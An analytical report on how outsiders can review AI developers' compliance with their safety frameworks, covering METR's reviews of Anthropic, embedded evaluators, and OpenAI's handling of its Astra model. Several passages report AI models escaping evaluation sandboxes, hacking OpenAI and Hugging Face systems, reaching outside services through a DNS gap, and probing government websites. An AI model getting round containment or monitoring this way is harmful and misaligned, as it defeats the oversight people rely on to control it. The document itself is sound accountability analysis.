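In a May 2025 paper, Homewood and colleagues reported finding no practical guidance on how to review compliance with a safety framework. They set out options for six questions about such reviews and grouped the options into three levels of ambition. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

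| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What do they see? | How the company says it governs itself | Also its internal procedures, with staff interviews | Also daily practice and technical systems |
| How do they judge? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
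| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What does a breach delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until a few key areas comply | Certain actions, until key areas comply |
| When? | As the need arises | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a specific thing that a reviewer can check. If a framework promises tests every six months, the control could be a dated test report for each half-year. Turning a framework into controls exposes its vague clauses, because nobody can write a control for "may solicit input". But a developer with a loose framework has little to breach and could be found in breach less often than a stricter rival, so the analyst should publish compliance results next to the score for commitment strength.

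Yearly reviews also work poorly for companies that often rewrite their rules. A review of Anthropic's conduct from August 2025 to July 2026 would have to cover six versions of its policy, from 2.2 to 3.4, and the reviewer would need to establish which version applied on the day of each decision. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by an event, and a major revision or release would be a sensible trigger.

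They expect a review to improve compliance partly because people do better work when they know an audit is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. The research they cite is about other kinds of audit, so the size of the effect for AI developers is unknown. The benefit to competitors is more specific to this field, because some frameworks define acceptable risk relative to what rivals do. An independent report would give those rivals better evidence than a press release.

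An external review requires fees, interviews and the time of lawyers and senior managers. Some of these don't shrink with the scope of the review, so they burden small companies most. Staff may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and a report that wrongly finds no problems could leave everyone less careful than before. The paper's authors include staff of METR and SaferAI, and it names METR as a possible reviewer. Some of them therefore work for organisations with an interest in the idea, though they discuss its drawbacks at length.

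A company can commission the review it promised without the public hearing about it. One option in the paper is to disclose nothing, and even under the minimalist version outsiders learn only that a review occurred. If Anthropic or G42 has published no compliance review, that alone doesn't prove it failed to commission one. An analyst should ask each company for the reviewer's name, the date and the version reviewed, and record a refusal as missing evidence.

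### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

METR has published several outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. They examine whether Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk is sound, which Homewood and colleagues would call a question of adequacy, not compliance.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion, which shows that a reviewer in this arrangement could publish an unwelcome finding.

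*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Under the review's terms, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part.

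The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement may not last, since the models' abilities are the part of the argument most likely to change.

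Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Even so, readers can't check everything in the review. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers don't get to see those examples.

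### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much closer arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risk could keep up. The first step of his plan is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. These tasks cover at least two of the four kinds of review, including compliance. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

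Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for other developers to do the same. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access, that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and that talks with Hugging Face and others were at an early stage. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic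 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

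| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Speed of AI research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report, other internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

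Anthropic could have vetoed one of the reviews, but that review was published in full. The November team had far better access, yet most of the evidence was removed from its review, probably because the team had seen much more that was worth hiding. Deeper access makes a reviewer's judgement better informed, but can leave readers less able to check it. An analyst should therefore ask separately whether the company can block a report, whether it can remove evidence, and whether the reviewer may disclose the removal.

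METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and wrote that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. This is well short of publishing the evidence, but readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

A companion review shows what access to a private report can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the report that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research from AI at less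 than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders would not have known how close the estimate was to double without a reviewer who could compare the two versions.

No known version of Anthropic's framework includes any of this, because version 3.4 dates from July and the commitment from September. The framework therefore scores zero for written provisions on embedded evaluators, and the analyst should record the arrangement as practice. In November, Amodei (2026) described such voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time".

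### Why developers limit review, and the replies

Security is the most concrete reason. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights, and could leak that information or have it stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although the figure is not specific to reviewers. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, and that it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

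The usual reply is that banks and cloud companies have the same problem and still let outsiders in. A developer can log every file a reviewer opens, divide the work so that nobody sees everything, vet reviewers like employees, and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace, which should reduce how much material leaves the building. The review may also find weaknesses that the company can fix. These are good arguments for giving reviewers access, but they don't address publication.

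**Confidentiality** is harder to answer. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. It gave a similar reason for the November redactions, saying the removed information could speed up other developers. A regulator worried about a race might accept that reason, since publishing a faster way to train models would make the race worse. But the same reason also covers ordinary trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which kind of information was redacted. One remedy, suggested by Homewood and colleagues, is a public summary with a fuller report for selected stakeholders, which could include a government body able to judge whether each redaction was necessary.

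Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted reviewers can replace public evidence. Companies make few structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A reviewer therefore has to form an opinion rather than check facts against a standard, as an accountant would. Cotra values third-party review but thinks the science is not yet mature enough to support the way people talk about auditing, and that standards can't develop if everyone relies on judgements whose basis is hidden. The November assessment, which came six weeks after she wrote this, supports her view fairly well. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers would most want to see the evidence in such cases.

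Her objection applies less to compliance. A reviewer needs no theory of misalignment to check whether a company ran a test it promised. This is a reason to start with the procedural reviews that Anthropic promised in version 2.2, even though they can't show that a model is safe.

Few qualified reviewers exist, partly because companies and critics want both expertise and independence, which tend to exclude each other. Anthropic requires evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company. People with that expertise have often worked at the laboratories or know people who work there. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, quoting METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these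 would probably have to step aside.

METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the November work but no payment, so the objection is about friendships and careers more than fees. Pairing an evaluation firm with an accounting firm would help somewhat, since the accountants could check procedure and the evaluators could judge the technical claims. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Independence is also less critical when a test is repeatable, because a second team can run it.

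Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The comparison with banking is weak here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The legislation proposed in Amodei's November essay would partly address this, since embedded evaluators are one of its five principles, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September already asks for an independent auditor or evaluator, but a statute could stop a company from ending the arrangement on its own. The statute would also have to specify who decides on redactions. Otherwise, an evaluator with a legal right of entry could still have to publish a conclusion without the evidence for it.

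## Checking what developers did against what they wrote

Outsiders can rarely watch a developer apply its framework, so most checks rely on company announcements, test reports, news coverage and court filings. This evidence is patchy, but it can show whether a company kept a particular promise on a particular occasion. The analyst should test one clause against one event at a time, because a company may keep one promise while breaking another.

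### Testing one clause against one event

The test has six steps:

1. Find the version in force on the day of the event. Copy the clause and any exceptions elsewhere in the document.
2. Decide whether events met the trigger. Record separately when the developer first suspected this, when it reached a decision and when it told the public.
3. List each act the clause requires, what the act covers and what ends the duty.
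4. Date what the developer did, and note whether the evidence comes from the company or from someone else.
5. Check whether the developer changed the clause before the act fell due.
6. Choose a code from the table below, once on the reading most favourable to the developer and once on the strictest reasonable reading. If the codes differ, publish both.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did everything the clause required, on time |
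| Partly kept | It did some of what the clause required, or did it late |
| Broken | The clause applied, no exception covered the case, and the developer did not act |
| Amended first | It changed the clause before the act fell due, and the new text no longer required the act |
| Never triggered | Nothing has met the trigger |
| Unobservable | Public evidence can't show whether the clause applied or what the developer did |

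The analyst can use these codes to calculate the implementation fraction defined earlier. Leaving out unobservable cases would reward secrecy, and counting them as failures would assume guilt, so the analyst should report a range. For example, if a clause applied on ten occasions and the developer kept it on four, partly kept it on one, broke it on one and left no evidence about the other four, the range is 4/10 to 8/10. The analyst should count "amended first" cases separately, because treating them as "never triggered" would reward a company for removing a rule just before it applied.

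### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented test of a halt clause so far. It began in July, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have crossed the company's highest cyber threshold.

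| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored some under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise its framework |
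| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was in force. Its halt clause requires OpenAI to stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. Its appendix describes safeguards and security practices only for the High tier, so OpenAI had to write something new before the halt could end.

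The date of the trigger is debatable. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the designation 25 days later. By then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

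OpenAI stopped only part of its work. On 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements and continued, while OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and customer products also continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI was slowing Astra's development "as required" by its framework, but the framework uses the word "halt".

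The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. *Path to Astra* says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July. Much of the pause therefore probably took place before 7 August, and there was no reason to apply the halt clause before that date. The restrictions on Astra and the hold on the large run meant for future versions of Astra are better evidence.

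### Two readings of the halt clause

On the favourable reading, OpenAI kept its promise. The clause applies when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. It restricted the work anyway. When it confirmed the designation on 1 September, it already had stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. If those rules amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending the halt by the time the clause applied. The clause also requires OpenAI only to specify the protections, not to finish building them.

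On the strict reading, Astra had probably crossed the threshold by 7 August, whether or not OpenAI was sure of it, because the September designation rested on further testing of the same model. The clause stops "further development" and makes no exception for work that meets new security controls. OpenAI also published nothing that it called a Critical standard. As of 18 August, it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, which suggests that the list of requirements was unfinished while some Astra training continued. In the framework, OpenAI also said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so.

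The strict reading fits the scope of the clause better, because a promise to halt development means little if the company can continue any work it considers safe enough. The favourable reading has some support on timing, since the text doesn't cover what to do about a model that might be Critical. The fairest single code is "partly kept", with a range from "broken" to "kept".

A dated internal document could settle most of the dispute. If OpenAI wrote down a Critical standard before it allowed Astra work to continue, it complied with the clause. If no such standard existed on 28 August, OpenAI violated the clause, on the strict reading, by restarting the large run. OpenAI could publish the document's date and a summary of it without revealing how its defences work.

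Other provisions of version 2 get different codes for the same events:

| Provision | Public evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | OpenAI announced new controls the day after its assessment | Kept |
| Halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard | Some work stopped, some continued, and no standard is public | Partly kept |
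| Sufficiently minimise risk while a Critical model is in development | OpenAI decides what is sufficient | Unobservable |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards | The three posts on Astra do not mention the group | Unobservable |
| Review the framework at least once a year | A review that changes nothing may leave no public trace | Unobservable |

The framework lets the company's leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so even proof that the group had played no part would not establish a breach. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee has something close to a right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The posts do not mention the committee either.

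### The pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the pause covered use of the models with tools. The pause was broader than the August restrictions, which had let compliant Astra work continue.

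No clause in version 2 clearly required the pause. The halt clause depends on a model's capabilities, but this incident was a failure of containment. The closest provision says that if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, which doesn't require a pause. However, if the agent ran on a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also had to keep the risk sufficiently low during development, which might have required a pause. The analyst can code the review as "kept", since OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. The analyst can record the pause as practice that went beyond the text.

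In August, OpenAI wrote that when monitoring flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. In the 20 September incident, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Unless the alert fell into a lower category, the response missed the company's own standard by about two hours. OpenAI had described the time limit as current practice, not as a clause of the framework, so missing it doesn't count as breaking a commitment. The case is still useful because outsiders can rarely compare a stated time limit with a measured response.

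Press reports at the time gave a different start date for the pause. Condon reported that the decision to pause came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI's later account dates the pause from 20 September. An analyst who used only the early reports would have concluded that OpenAI took five days to react.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can't tell when the company has met this condition.

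No identifiable successor to version 2 had appeared by early December, despite the promised rewrite. OpenAI's November account describes safety reviews between the stages of research, internal use and release, but presents them as current practice. Even after a new version appears, the analyst should judge the August events by version 2.

### Three cases from 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's halt clause has no equivalent rule, which is why the meaning of "cannot rule out" mattered so much in August 2026.

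The main clause is therefore coded "kept", although outsiders can test whether the released model refuses requests much more easily than they can test how well its weights are protected. Protection against sophisticated insiders needs a separate code. Anthropic had narrowed that requirement eight days earlier, so on the broader reading of the old text the code is "amended first". An analyst who checked only the policy in force on 22 May would miss the amendment.

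xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's tests and safeguards. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. But xAI's framework was still a draft, and it applied only to future models not yet in development. No framework clause covered Grok 4, so the right code is "never triggered", even if omitting the model card was poor practice.

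In its draft framework, xAI said it planned to publish a revised version within three months, by 10 May. It published the final framework on 20 August, together with a model card for Grok 4. Because "plans to" is not a binding promise, xAI arguably broke no commitment. If the plan is treated as a commitment, xAI partly kept it, publishing the framework more than three months late.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

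The dispute is partly about what counts as a release. Google labelled the March version "experimental" and did not make the model generally available until June. The card was early if the duty to report begins with general availability, but late if it begins when the public can use the model, in which case the code is "partly kept". The second reading makes more sense for a safety commitment, because a dangerous model can do the same harm under an experimental label. A clause could prevent this dispute by tying the report to the first day anyone outside the company can use the model.

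### A study of the White House commitments

The most systematic check of what companies did against what they promised predates most of these events and concerns an earlier pledge. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour.

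OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security that it hadn't described publicly would get zero. Under the event-based test, many of the zeros would become "unobservable". The researchers treated missing information as part of the problem and recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. That is reasonable for a public promise, but it means that readers can't tell from the 17 per cent figure how well companies protect their models.

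The study also covers a different kind of promise. The White House commitments applied more or less continuously, whereas the main clauses of a safety framework apply only when triggered. A company could score 83 per cent on the White House commitments without ever having triggered a halt clause.

### What legal enforcement can reveal

A court or regulator can demand documents that outsiders lack, such as records showing when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, and it lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major training run, but an investigation could expose internal test results, emails and decisions.

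SB 53 may not cover the clause at issue in August, OpenAI's promise to halt development. That promise appears in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight. California could argue that the two documents work together, since the legal one draws on the voluntary one, but even a clear breach of the promise might not clearly break the law.

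One early allegation under SB 53 depends largely on how a table is laid out. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that version 2 of its safety framework requires at the High cyber tier, where OpenAI had placed the model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act by themselves over long periods.

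The watchdog has the better argument based on the text, though not a conclusive one. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the column that explains the risk, but doesn't make it a condition in the column that lists the required safeguards. A reader could still infer that a safeguard is unnecessary where its stated reason doesn't apply. The event-based test would give "broken" on the watchdog's reading and "kept" on the other. California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 in this case or any other.

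The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That argument doesn't depend on the framework, because a company can be careless without breaking any promise it has published. The reported allegation doesn't show whether the state will also use the framework as evidence. Version 2 warned that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks, and the state could cite that warning to show that the company had foreseen this kind of failure.

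An analyst should therefore infer no more from a judgment or settlement than it establishes. A finding of negligence would provide little evidence about whether the developer complied with its framework, and a settlement without an admission would provide even less. Documents disclosed during the case may be more useful than its outcome.

### Which events reach the public

Developers usually decide which incidents to disclose. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the policy OpenAI described in November, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. The policy is better than having no route to publication, but the people who decide what outsiders learn all work for the company.

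Developers that look harder for problems have more to disclose. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the monitored models. More reported incidents after August could mean worse behaviour, better detection or both. A developer that reports nothing may have well-behaved models or may not be looking for problems. Comparisons of incident counts should therefore state how much of each company's activity was monitored at the time.

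Detection by outsiders can correct part of this bias. In September, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Such reports are most likely when a model interacts with someone else's system, and nobody outside the company would notice if the company skipped a test.

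Public reports can also conflict about who is responsible for applying a framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records that the company says the team remains. Until better evidence appears, the analyst should code any clause that depends on the team's work as "unobservable".

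### Promises that nothing has tested

Many halt clauses have never applied. An analyst should treat the code "never triggered" as neutral and should not count even a long run of such codes as evidence that a company is reliable, because a company that has never had to halt has not shown whether it would.

Drills can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's first framework provided for safety drills, but version 2 prioritised continuous attempts to break the safeguards over them. By November 2026, the company had built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A drill could check that figure, and an outside evaluator could watch. A successful drill would show that OpenAI can stop quickly, which was in doubt after the two and a half hours in September. Only a real case can test whether its leaders would give the order during an important run.

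### Good conduct that no text required

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also stopped some of its training, pausing work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises delays only in two scenarios that involve automated AI research, so no commitment seems to have required this pause. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the safeguards were not yet fully in place during the pause.

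OpenAI's decision on 28 September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because the company did not say which standard the model fell short of. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. If the bar was the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards before release, OpenAI kept a commitment, but if it was a separate internal standard, the delay was voluntary.

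The analyst should record voluntary restraint in a separate column, not in the implementation fraction. Counting it in the fraction would credit the framework with conduct it may not have caused, and would let a generous act in one area offset a broken promise in another. Ignoring it would be unfair to the companies, because a pause that nobody required is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay for the sake of safety. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders little to hold the company to. No clause set the terms of Anthropic's pause, so nobody can say whether several weeks was long enough.
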